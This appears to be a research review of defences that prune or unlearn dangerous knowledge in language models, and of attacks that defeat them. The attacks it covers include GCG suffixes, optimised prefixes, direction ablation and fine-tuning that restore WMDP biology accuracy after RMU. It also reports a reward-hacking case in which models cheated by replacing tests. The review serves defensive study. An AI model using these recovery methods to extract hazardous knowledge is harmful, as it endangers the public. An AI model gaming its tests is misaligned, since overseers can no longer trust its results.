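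In the same experiment, ranking heads by how much they attend to the jailbreak text would have been a poor way to choose them. The team tested three models on up to 198 requests each, using several hand-written wrappers around the request. The wrappers drew attention away from the request and toward the wrapper text, but by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. The team had expected jailbreaks to succeed by causing this shift. The ranking that worked best on new prompts used a simple measure of how much the size of each head's output changed. All the jailbreaks were fixed, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an attacker optimised against the remaining heads.

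### Removing a circuit for one token

Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) report the largest reduction in attack success for this kind of defence, "up to 80%", in *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat against suffixes from an improved version of GCG. They removed connections between components rather than heads. They trained a mask to find the 5% of connections that best reproduced the start of a compliant answer, then cut those connections while the model chose its first token and used the intact model to write the rest.

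With the better of two masks, the model refused 80% of attacks on a general set of harmful requests and 48% on a set about hacking and theft. As a control, the team replaced the first token with a random one, and the model already refused 30% and 28% of attacks, respectively. Part of the benefit therefore came just from disrupting an attack that depended on one exact opening.

When the circuit was left out for more than one token, the model produced nonsense. Even with it left out for a single token, the model tended to give the same repetitive opening whatever the prompt. Mehrbod and colleagues didn't measure the effect on ordinary requests, so the gain can't be weighed against any loss of usefulness. An attacker could also aim for harmful answers that begin differently, which this test didn't cover.

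### Is refusal easier to remove than harmful output?

Removing refusal has been easier for attackers who can change a model's weights than removing harmful output has been for defenders. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that one direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*). If no single direction controls the ability to write harmful text in the same way, a defender has many more parts to find.

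Orgad and colleagues tested how many neighbouring layers they had to prune to suppress each behaviour. They removed the weights they had already chosen for that behaviour, but only within a limited range of layers. Pruning within five to seven layers, 11% to 16% of the model, reduced refusal as much as pruning throughout. For harmful output, no range covering a quarter of the model had nearly as much effect as pruning throughout. In Llama, the best eight-layer range left harmfulness at 0.61, compared with 0.67 without pruning and 0.35 with all the chosen weights removed. Pruning within half the layers (16) was enough in Llama, but not in the Qwen models.

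This is the best direct evidence for the asymmetry, but "spread out" here means across layers. The weights were still very few, and pruning them affected almost every type of harm. A small set of weights scattered through the model can be as much of a bottleneck as a small set in one place, provided the defender can find it. The findings on safety-trained models support this more hopeful view.

Other results suggest that the set of pruned weights is incomplete. Lower-ranked weights also contributed to harmful answers, two of the three pruned models remained fairly harmful under the combined attack, and many-shot prompts largely got around the pruning in Llama. The study of rerouted computation by Wagle and colleagues weakly supports this, since silencing a few features did not stop any of its four successful jailbreaks. A defender also can't assume that every unwanted ability is as separable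 as harmful answers were, because pruning factual knowledge in the same way weakened other abilities too.

Refusal is more complicated than a single direction might suggest. Orgad and colleagues removed it from Llama with two methods, one of which pruned about 2,600 times as many weights as the other. The two sets of weights barely overlapped, yet both models largely stopped refusing. Breaking a behaviour by pruning one set of weights therefore doesn't show that pruning other weights wouldn't also break it. An attacker needs only one route, so a defender trying to stop harmful output has to worry about every route that remains.

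Larger models might make the defender's task easier. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the team couldn't separate harmful output from ordinary ability. They could at 7 billion, with noticeable damage to ordinary ability, and at 14 and 32 billion, with much less. But the 32-billion-parameter model was also the most harmful of the four after the combined attack and after harmless fine-tuning. The team hadn't tuned the pruning to reduce harm as far as possible, and they caution against reading much into differences between models.

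## Does removing dangerous knowledge hold against chosen inputs?

Orgad and colleagues tried to stop models from writing harmful answers, whereas unlearning is meant to remove the dangerous facts. If unlearning worked, no jailbreak could extract those facts, however many pathways an attacker found.

### Deleting knowledge and blocking access to it

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Honus Wagner played baseball. The developer could change the weights so that nothing in the network links Wagner's name to the sport, or train an early layer to scramble its output whenever the name comes up, so that later layers get no usable input. Both models would fail to answer questions about Wagner's sport. But the scrambling model still contains the fact, and an attacker who prevented the scrambling would get the answer.

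In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort methods by whether their designers meant to remove knowledge or only to suppress it. They class RMU, the best-known method for unlearning dangerous knowledge, as suppression, along with methods that locate and prune the weights responsible for the knowledge. Pruning deletes those weights permanently, but the remaining weights may still hold the knowledge. Ren and colleagues think suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge, whereas a law that entitles people to have their data deleted may require removal. Suppression is enough for a safety defence only if it holds on every input an attacker can send.

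Ordinary test scores don't show whether dangerous knowledge has been removed from a model or only blocked. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) mentions a method that had the best results on the standard benchmark at the time, even though it leaves the model's weights unchanged. It detects dangerous questions and corrupts them before they reach the model. By the paper's stricter standard, unlearning fails if anyone can recover substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data almost unrelated to the removed knowledge.

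### How WMDP measures hazardous knowledge

That standard benchmark is WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to or is close to dangerous material, but the team left out anything that reviewers considered sensitive. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability.

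Li and colleagues checked whether this proxy tracks more dangerous knowledge by testing models on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. The models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. But a low score is reassuring only if the model has lost the knowledge, because a model that has the facts but can't retrieve them when asked an ordinary question also scores 25%.

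### How RMU works

Li and colleagues also proposed RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which they first called CUT. It fine-tunes a model so that dangerous text fills the residual stream with noise. Training minimises

average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c*·*u*‖² over dangerous text + *α* × average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖² over harmless text

where *h*(*t*) is the model's activation vector for token *t* at a chosen layer and *h*₀(*t*) is the original model's vector for the same token. The vector *u* is random but fixed, *c* sets its length, and *α* sets the balance between the two goals. On dangerous text the activations move towards the same meaningless vector, and on harmless text they stay where they were. CUT had a slightly different target. It shifted activations in the direction that separates a prompt calling the model a novice from one calling it an expert.

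RMU does not remove any components. It changes weights in only three early layers of the 32-layer model Zephyr-7B, so any knowledge of biology stored in the later layers is still there.

CUT looked very good on the benchmark, lowering Zephyr's score from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity. Zephyr's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The main side effect was on neighbouring subjects, where scores dropped sharply in introductory virology and computer security.

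Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, compare methods like RMU to a backdoor. Training ties words from the dangerous documents to noise, and those words then act as triggers. Even one of them in an ordinary question can spoil the answer. The team also works out why noise lowers a score without deleting anything. If *ℓ*(*z*) is the loss on the correct answer given activations *z*, adding small random noise of variance *μ* changes the expected loss to about

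*ℓ*(*z*) + (*μ*/2) × Tr(*H*)

where Tr(*H*) measures how sharply the loss curves upward around *z*. The correct answer becomes less likely, yet the weights that compute it from clean activations haven't changed. The derivation assumes that the noise is small and the loss is locally convex, and RMU's noise need not be small, so this is more an intuition than a description of RMU.

### A search that failed and one that worked

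Li and colleagues tested whether GCG, the gradient search for suffixes, could get past CUT. They slightly reworded one biology question and one cybersecurity question so that the original model, Yi-34B, refused to answer. GCG got the correct answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps. The model unlearned with CUT was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a data-centre GPU.

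Two questions are a very small sample, and the team called the experiment qualitative. But the team also ran the same search on the unprotected model, where it worked, and many tests lack such a control.

Łucki and colleagues then designed a search around the way RMU works. It looked for a prefix, text placed before the question, that would make the defended model's activations resemble those of the original. They attacked three versions of Zephyr-7B. One had been trained with RMU and another with NPO (negative preference optimisation), which makes unwanted answers less likely than they were in the original model. For comparison, they trained the third with DPO, a common form of safety training, to refuse dangerous questions. They fitted each prefix on six questions and then used it on the whole biology test.

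The table gives accuracy on that test, where the original model scored 64.4%. It also includes three attacks that interfere with the model itself.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Optimised prefix | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Removing one direction per layer from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Pruning weights that hold the score down | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
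| Fine-tuning on five examples from the dangerous documents | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

Text alone recovered about 70% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, compared with 58% for refusal training and 47% for NPO. So RMU, which is meant to delete knowledge, gave no more protection against this attack than teaching the model to refuse. NPO resisted the attack best, but it had also lowered the model's MMLU score by 6 points, compared with 1 point for RMU. On the cybersecurity questions, where there was less to recover, the prefix raised RMU's score from 27.7% to 35.3%, about halfway back to the original 42.6%.

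The position of the optimised text helps explain the different result. Tokens can't influence the ones before them, so once RMU has filled a question with noise, a suffix comes too late to remove it. A prefix can change how the model reads the question and prevent the noise from appearing. The noise also interferes with the search. Łucki and colleagues warn that ordinary GCG works poorly in its presence, which can make this kind of unlearning look more secure than it is. A search method that succeeds on the original model may therefore be unsuitable for the defended one.

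The two experiments can't be compared directly because they used different models, questions and versions of the method. Łucki and colleagues also had far more access than the attacker RMU was designed to stop. They needed the weights of the defended model, plus those of either the original model or a copy in which fine-tuning had undone the unlearning. Their results don't show that someone who sees only a model's replies could find such a prefix. But the prefix is ordinary input, so anyone who obtained one could send it through an interface.

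A second text attack on RMU used the model's activations to choose changes to the surface form of each question. On the changed questions, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original model. Changes chosen without the activations had barely helped.

The prefixes are strong evidence that text can reach the knowledge, but much weaker evidence that an attacker would get usable advice. The score only measures whether the model rates the right letter as more likely than three others. Some prefixes also restored the RMU model's ability to answer in sentences, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes that produced the highest accuracy didn't always restore this ability.

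### Recovery through activations and small amounts of training

Removing directions from the activations gives the clearest evidence that RMU had blocked the knowledge without deleting it. At each layer, Łucki and colleagues measured the average difference between the defended model's activations and the original's, then removed the direction of that difference whenever the defended model ran. The RMU model's score returned to 64.7%, slightly above the original's, without changing any weights. For RMU, removing the direction at the three retrained layers was enough.

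Earlier attempts to read the knowledge out of the network found almost none. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the unlearned model's activations, and these did little better than chance. Łucki and colleagues tried to decode answers from every layer of the RMU model and got 31.8% at the best layer. The noise hid the facts from these tools as well as from the output, so a failed attempt to decode a fact is poor evidence that a model has lost it.

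Fine-tuning on only ten examples of general biology, from documents that the unlearning was supposed to leave alone, brought accuracy back to 61.6% for RMU, 57.0% for refusal training and 52.7% for NPO. A thousand examples restored it fully in all three. Li and colleagues had already acknowledged that their method doesn't prevent relearning once the weights are public.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, went further and removed the answers from the relearning data. (This is a different team from the one that studied attention slipping.) They made a Llama-2 model forget text from the Harry Potter books, then retrained it on passages without any sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model output "Emily" before retraining and "Hermione Granger" afterward. They did the same with invented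 authors, training on one of an author's books and recovering the title of another.

These attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time when the unlearning was light. The success rate fell as the team unlearned for longer, and with the invented authors it also fell after more than 40 steps of retraining. Heavier unlearning therefore makes recovery harder, but it may also do more damage to the rest of the model.

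Hu and colleagues point out that an attacker doesn't always need the weights for this kind of relearning, because some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an interface.

### Tampering as a guide to text attacks

Attacks on activations and weights may also help developers estimate how well text attacks could work. Che, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), using 65 versions of Llama-3-8B made with eight unlearning methods. They attacked each version with five kinds of optimised or hand-written text and six kinds of tampering. The table shows biology scores for five of the methods, and the last column rates general chat quality.

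| Method | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | Chat quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with adversarial training on activations | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting, used in Circuit Breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
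| TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Tampering with the model recovered most of the accuracy lost to every unlearning method except TAR, and fine-tuning could undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps. Attacks through input text recovered much less, at most 14 points on any method and only 2 on representation rerouting.

Che and colleagues used existing attacks without redesigning them for each defence, so their text results, which suggest that several of these defences would be good enough for a model behind an interface, may be too optimistic. Their best text attack raised RMU's score by 8 points, whereas the prefix that Łucki and colleagues built for RMU raised it by 24 points on another model. Representation rerouting might also look much weaker against a search designed for it.

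Che and colleagues found that models that were easier to tamper with also tended to be easier to attack with text. Fine-tuning generally recovered more than the best text attack, so they propose using it as a cautious estimate of what an unknown text attack might achieve. The results from Łucki and colleagues fit this pattern, as fine-tuning on five examples beat the prefix on all three of their models for both biology and cybersecurity.

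The estimate is very loose, however. For representation rerouting, the true limit for text attacks could be anywhere from 28% to about 66%. Tampering also doesn't always beat text attacks, which did better on the original model. When Che and colleagues analysed how success varied across models, three factors accounted for 89% of the variation. The largest mainly separated the two strongest fine-tuning attacks from the other attacks, which suggests that fine-tuning partly measures something different. A model that survives fine-tuning is probably safe from text attacks, but one that doesn't may or may not be.

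### Did the attack supply the answers?

An optimised input can put information into a model as well as draw it out. With enough freedom, a search can find text that makes a model give almost any chosen answer, whether or not the model already knew that answer. This is even easier when the attacker can adjust the input vectors directly. If an attacker tuned an input until a model said "baseball", that would reveal nothing about what the model remembers about Wagner, because the input itself would have supplied the answer.

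Testing the same input on new questions mostly solves this problem. Łucki and colleagues fitted each prefix on six questions, whose answers amount to six letters. Raising the RMU model's score from 29.9% to 53.9% on the full biology test of 1,273 questions means about 305 more correct answers. The prefix couldn't have contained them, because the search never used those questions. The original model, which still had the knowledge, guided the search, but it could only add information about the six questions. Che and colleagues also required each attack to work on any question, for the same reason.

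An input that works on every question might still raise scores by making the model better at multiple-choice tests. That seems to have happened with the original Llama model, which gained 5 points from the best text attack even though nobody had removed any of its knowledge. Gains of 1 or 2 points on an unlearned model are therefore very weak evidence that an attack recovered knowledge. The ideal comparison would be a model trained without the dangerous documents. If the same attack improved that model's score just as much, the attack wouldn't be recovering anything.

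When an attacker recovers answers by removing directions, it is harder to argue that the attack itself supplied them. The attacker computes each direction from averages over many prompts, without searching for any particular answer, and one direction per layer can't store the answers to a thousand separate questions.

Fine-tuning could teach the model the removed facts again. Ten examples of general biology could hardly teach hundreds of specialised answers, and Hu and colleagues checked that the test questions couldn't be answered from their data. Łucki and colleagues also cite a study by Deeb and Roger, who retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts and recovered others that weren't directly related. The strongest tampering results from Che and colleagues are harder to interpret because some of their fine-tuning used papers from the dangerous set itself, which could have contained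 some of the answers. However, 16 steps is very little time to learn them.

### Hardened methods and newer tests

Developers have tried to make unlearning harder to undo. In tests by Che and colleagues, training RMU against attacks on its own activations didn't help. The hardened version scored higher than plain RMU before any attack, after the best text attack, and after the best tampering attack. TAR, which aims to resist fine-tuning, limited the best attack to 36%. But its chat quality fell from 0.78 to 0.12, and the model often struggled to write fluent text, so much of its resistance may have come from general damage. Łucki and colleagues report that TAR prevents some fine-tuning attacks and has no effect on others.

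Dang and colleagues worked on a different weakness, which is that an unlearned model can fail on ordinary questions that happen to contain a trigger word. During training, they add small random noise to the activations for harmless text, which makes the model less sensitive to triggers. This makes the model more useful to honest users, but it isn't designed to stop anyone from recovering the dangerous knowledge.

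Comparing such methods has been difficult because each team chose its own attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) is a shared framework for running tampering attacks and measuring harmfulness and general ability afterwards. A comparison that includes TAR would need both measurements.

The most recent test of text attacks found alarmingly high success rates, though they should be read with some caution. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (August 2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues taught a Llama model with 3 billion parameters about 200 invented authors, then used four methods to make it forget two of those authors. On a standard measure of how closely a model resembles one that never saw the data, three methods scored between 0.92 and 1.00 out of 1, and the fourth, RMU, scored 0.77. A second language model then wrote questions to draw out the facts and revised the ones that failed. These attacks succeeded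 between 72.8% and 84.3% of the time, compared with 87.5% before unlearning.

The threshold for success was lenient. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success. A person checked ten replies and found that the judge was right on seven. In two of the three errors, the judge had counted a plausible but false answer as a leak. Interpreting the success rates would also require the rate for a model not trained on text about these authors, since some of its guesses would pass too.

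In the paper's main example, a model correctly answered after unlearning that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. But the question included his name, and "Al-Kuwaiti" means "the Kuwaiti", so a model with no information about him might have given the same answer.

Gupta and colleagues also translated the original questions into seven languages, without trying to attack the model. Only 3% of the replies leaked the answer, by a different measure that counted overlapping words. German had the highest rate, at 10%, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese produced no leaks. The two measures aren't comparable, but the low rate suggests that changing the language wasn't enough to recover the answers. The multi-step questions that Shah and colleagues asked about real people were more successful, and they didn't need a search either.

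### Removing knowledge by location

RMU and NPO don't involve locating the weights that store a fact. If a defender could find those weights, pruning them might delete the knowledge instead of blocking access to it.

Orgad and colleagues tested whether their pruning method could remove knowledge. They used the models' answers to 1,000 trivia questions to choose weights, then pruned increasing numbers of them. Pruning to remove harmful output had reduced trivia accuracy only slightly. But when they targeted trivia, the ability to write harmful text fell roughly in proportion to trivia accuracy in all three models.

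The researchers suggest that factual recall relies on basic language mechanisms that many other tasks share. The choice of side effect may also matter. A detailed harmful answer needs facts, so some link between giving such answers and recalling facts is expected. Trivia also covers a very wide range of subjects. Knowledge of one narrow subject might be easier to separate, but this experiment didn't test that.

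Finding where a fact is stored may not show where to remove it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that a standard technique for locating facts gave almost no guidance on which layer to edit to change them. Guo, Syed and colleagues had more success in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) by targeting the components that look up a fact, instead of choosing components by their effect on the output. Their edits held up better when the researchers changed the format of the question or tried to retrain the fact into the model.

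Both studies worked with short facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. Dangerous expertise consists of many connected facts, and a defender would have to find the lookup components for all of them, including facts that no test question covers.

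## Does it help to train the model for removal from the start?

Pruning and unlearning usually start from a finished model. The defender has to look for an unwanted ability wherever training put it, and may miss backup components that do little until others are removed. A developer who controls the training can force the ability into a known set of components and delete them afterward. They can also leave out the text that teaches the ability, so that there is nothing to delete.

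### Choosing where the model learns

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to force an ability into chosen components. Networks learn by backpropagation, which starts from the error in a prediction and works backward to calculate how each part of the network should change. Gradient routing blocks this signal on chosen paths. If *D*(*v*) is the signal that reaches a part *v*, then

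*D*(*v*) = sum of *α* × *D*(*u*) × ∂*u*/∂*v*

where the sum covers every part *u* that uses *v*'s output. Setting *α* to 1 everywhere gives ordinary backpropagation, and setting it to 0 stops the signal from passing from *u* back to *v*. The developer can choose *α* separately for each piece of text. Text on an unwanted subject then changes only the components reserved for it, although the whole network still helps to make every prediction.

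Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories, with the aim of later removing its ability to predict stories that mention trees or forests. They added extra neurons, routed the tree stories to them during training, and then deleted them. When only some of the tree stories were labelled, this worked better than leaving the labelled ones out of the training data, even after the model was retrained on 64 tree stories. When all of them were labelled, the model trained without those stories resisted retraining best.

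A second model had 0.7 billion parameters, and the team routed just 20 words related to virology. Deleting the reserved neurons at first damaged the model broadly, raising the loss by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on ordinary text. The team repaired the model with a little ordinary text, then retrained it on two virology documents. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level for virology and 0.03 above it for ordinary text. Cloud and colleagues call these results striking, and the gap shows that the removal was targeted. But a rise of 0.18 means that the correct next token is typically only about 17% less likely than before the deletion, so the model is far from having forgotten virology. The experiments tested retraining but did not test prompts chosen by an attacker.

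### Text that nobody labelled

Routing can beat filtering on partly labelled data because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. If a filter misses a tree story, the whole model learns from it. With routing, the neurons reserved for trees are already good at predicting tree stories, so a missed story produces smaller errors and the rest of the network learns less from it. Absorption should also make backups less likely to form, but it can't rule them out, since GPT-2 small developed backups for its name movers in ordinary training.

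*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) refined the method and measured how much unwanted knowledge still leaks into the rest of the model. Its version, selective gradient masking, reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer. Text labelled as unwanted can update only these components. The model trains on some of the safe text with the reserved components switched off, so that it learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole model as usual.

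The team trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the unwanted ability, and left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. If the team had used a filter instead, all 144 million tokens would have counted in full. Larger models leaked less, but the largest had only 64 million parameters. Spanish is also very easy to tell apart from English, which made absorption easier. Dangerous biology mixed into a medical article would be a harder case.

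Shilov and colleagues came closer to this in a test on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject and a model of 254 million parameters. Bringing the loss on biology back to that of an untreated model took 92 million tokens of further biology training after masking, and 13 million after RMU, the unlearning method that fills dangerous text with noise. It also took 92 million after strict filtering, which dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well. Masking was as hard to undo as strict filtering, but it preserved more of the neighbouring subjects. They tested no prompt attacks, and their models were too small for exams such as WMDP, so these results only measure how well the models predict text.

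### A removable part for each source

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) did test optimised prompts in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. Their models have a shared set of neurons that is always active and a large pool of extra neurons called sinks. Each source of text, such as a single Wikipedia article, gets its own random selection of sinks. In their billion-parameter Wikipedia model, every article uses the 500 shared neurons and 100 of the 8,000 sinks.

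No one has to label which facts belong in the sinks. The shared neurons receive updates from every article, and these interfere with any fact that only one article mentions. That article's sinks get far less interference, so they learn the fact first. Once they let the model predict it correctly, little error remains to train it into the shared neurons. Facts that many articles mention stay in the shared neurons because each mention reinforces them. Switching off an article's sinks made the model lose most of the facts found only in that article, but it kept the ones that other articles also mentioned. Two standard unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate.

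To test attacks, the team trained another model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, with one set of sinks for the books. They used GCG to look for the shortest prompt that would make the model reproduce a passage. With the sinks off, the search did about as well as it did on a model that had never seen the books, a comparison that most tests of unlearning lack. Both models also learned at about the same speed when trained further on part of the books, whereas ten steps were enough to undo ordinary unlearning.

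This is good evidence, but it comes from one set of books and measures the copying of exact passages. An attacker seeking dangerous knowledge would want the facts in any wording. The team also switched the sinks off without deleting them, and anyone who has the weights could switch them back on. Permanently deleting them would affect other sources, because sources share some sink neurons. With the Wikipedia settings, each article uses one sink neuron in 80, so deleting the sinks of 80 articles would remove about 63% of the pool.

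### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, start from a model that already has the unwanted ability. Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The team first used a teacher that had never learned the ability, which was Korean in one experiment and multiplication and division in the other. They trained two students, one starting from a model that had the ability and the other from random weights, until both closely matched the teacher's outputs. When trained further, the first student relearned the ability quickly, while the second relearned it about as slowly as the teacher.

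Two models can therefore behave almost identically on a test set and still differ in what they have stored. The result also suggests a practical method, which is to unlearn the ability in the usual way and then distil the unlearned model into a new one. The student learns only from outputs, so knowledge that the teacher has but never shows doesn't pass to it. To save computation, Lee and colleagues also tried starting the student from a damaged copy of the teacher:

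*θ* = (1 − *α*) × *θ*₀ + *α* × *β* × *N*

where *θ*₀ stands for the unlearned model's weights, *N* is random noise and *β* sets its strength. At *α* = 0 the student is an exact copy, and at *α* = 1 nothing of the old model is left. More damage made the ability harder to relearn but took longer to repair. In models with 100 million parameters, the strongest setting matched a model retrained without the unwanted data.

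The results were less clear for Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, on the WMDP questions. Distillation slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by about 5%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short distillation, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

These experiments tested relearning, not optimised prompts. There is some reason to expect distillation to help against such prompts too. The prefixes that defeated RMU worked because the later layers still held the facts, and a student that starts from random weights would never have learned those facts. A damaged copy keeps some of the old weights, so it's harder to predict what a prompt search would find in it.

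### Leaving the text out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained the largest models in this group, with 6.9 billion parameters, after filtering out text related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. In one version, they removed every flagged document. In the other, a classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the last stage of training and restored some of them.

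The filtered models did no better than chance on biology questions where they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The team attacked them with prompts optimised by GCG and with prompts that included 16 solved questions. Filtering did better on average against GCG than Circuit Breakers, a method applied after training, but Circuit Breakers did better against the solved questions. Attacks on the activations raised scores on multiple-choice questions but not on the separate-answer version, so the models may have got better at guessing without recovering any biology. Always choosing the longest answer, for example, scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions.

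The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this isn't much training and that an attacker could run a few thousand more steps for very little money. They think good training data would be harder to get, since producing the WMDP data and questions cost more than $200,000.

Removing whole documents from the training data misses dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An unfiltered model could match the medical performance of their largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Matching a document-filtered model took about one thirtieth. Relearning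 medicine after token filtering took 13 times as much text as it did after RMU. They tested attacks that used further training, but not optimised prompts.

Small errors in the labels made token filtering much less effective. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some French from stray phrases in English documents. Filtering worked better as their models grew, but they warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous ability from the few samples that the filter misses.

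### When the prompt supplies the fact

Even perfect filtering of the training data can't stop a model from using a fact in its prompt. The kind of copying that GPT-2 small does with names also helps a model answer a biology question from a passage in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models 1,000 questions, each with a research paper summary that contained the answer, and the models did well. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training followed by the same test. An attacker who pastes in the complete answer gains little, because they already have it. A model that can search the web is more useful to them, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could often run the same search.

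The attacker may not need to supply the whole fact. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, imagine a model that has lost all its knowledge of tigers but still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped". A user can describe a big, striped cat, and the model can then reason about tigers. Removing "big" and "striped" as well would prevent this, but the model needs those concepts to recognise zebras. The paper doesn't test this argument experimentally, but it applies to every method here, including training from scratch without the unwanted text. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and replies.

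Sometimes the model can infer removed information without help from the prompt. In the Wikipedia tests by Ghosal and colleagues, some facts survived the removal of the only article that stated them. A model retrained without the article could also predict these facts, so related articles must have been enough. This is the correct result for an author who wants an article taken out of a model, but it means that deleting the obvious sources may not be enough for a developer trying to remove a dangerous ability.

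### Tendencies and general abilities

Knowledge is probably the easiest thing to filter out, because a precise fact comes from a small part of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works much less well for tendencies that don't depend on particular facts, such as being rude or agreeing to harmful requests. They tested models that another team had trained on filtered data, and these did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones. Filtering may still help a little. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the fifth of a fine-tuning dataset that pushed models most strongly toward unsafe answers reduced GCG's success rate by up to 22%.

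Routing has had more success with one tendency, reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in training by cheating, for example by replacing the test that its code has to pass. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) froze a finished model and added two sets of neurons. When a monitor caught the model cheating, only one set learned from that attempt, and the team later deleted that set. An 8-billion-parameter model cheated on up to 38% of attempts before the deletion. Afterward it almost never cheated, even in ways the monitor couldn't detect.

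The team also trained a model with 32 billion parameters on recorded examples and then told it to cheat. It didn't cheat on any of 99 tasks, whereas the original model cheated on about 30%. The result comes from a single training run and a fixed prompt. The original model could already cheat when told to, and the method left its weights frozen, so the ability is probably still there and a better prompt might bring it out.

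Another experiment shows that this worry is realistic. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a training method that keeps a tendency to give dangerous advice out of the finished model without deleting any components. The researchers used GCG to search for a 20-token system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message) that would bring the tendency back. The search succeeded on Gemma and OLMo but failed on Qwen. On Gemma, even prompts optimised against a different model produced believable dangerous advice in 41% to 44% of answers, compared with at most 16% for the base model.

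The ability to follow instructions would be even harder to isolate, and none of these teams tried. Nearly every conversation a model learns from involves an instruction, so a developer would have to route almost all of that data to the removable part. In a natively unlearnable model, anything that recurs across sources ends up in the shared neurons, which nobody can delete. Training for removal therefore looks much more promising for removing dangerous knowledge than for stopping prompt injection.

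### What it costs

All five main methods have faced further training, but only two have faced optimised text.

| Method | Largest model | Test with optimised text | What the developer has to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing, from Cloud and colleagues | 0.7 billion parameters | None | Labels for some of the unwanted text; a loss of general ability that grows with the amount of text routed |
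| Selective gradient masking, from Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | None | Labels for some of the text; 5% to 6% more computation |
| Natively unlearnable models, from Ghosal and colleagues | 1 billion | GCG, for the Harry Potter books | A source for every document, fixed before training |
| Distillation after unlearning, from Lee and colleagues | 2 billion | None | 60% to 80% of the computation for full retraining and labels for 0.01% of the data, in the small models |
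| Document filtering, from O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | GCG | A filter for all the data, which removed 8% to 9% of documents in its strict form; training from scratch |

Filtering took less than 1% of O'Brien and colleagues' training computation. The main expense is training a new model, which few developers would do just to remove one ability. The extra expense is modest for a developer who is about to train a model anyway. Selective gradient masking produces two models from one training run, a full version for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

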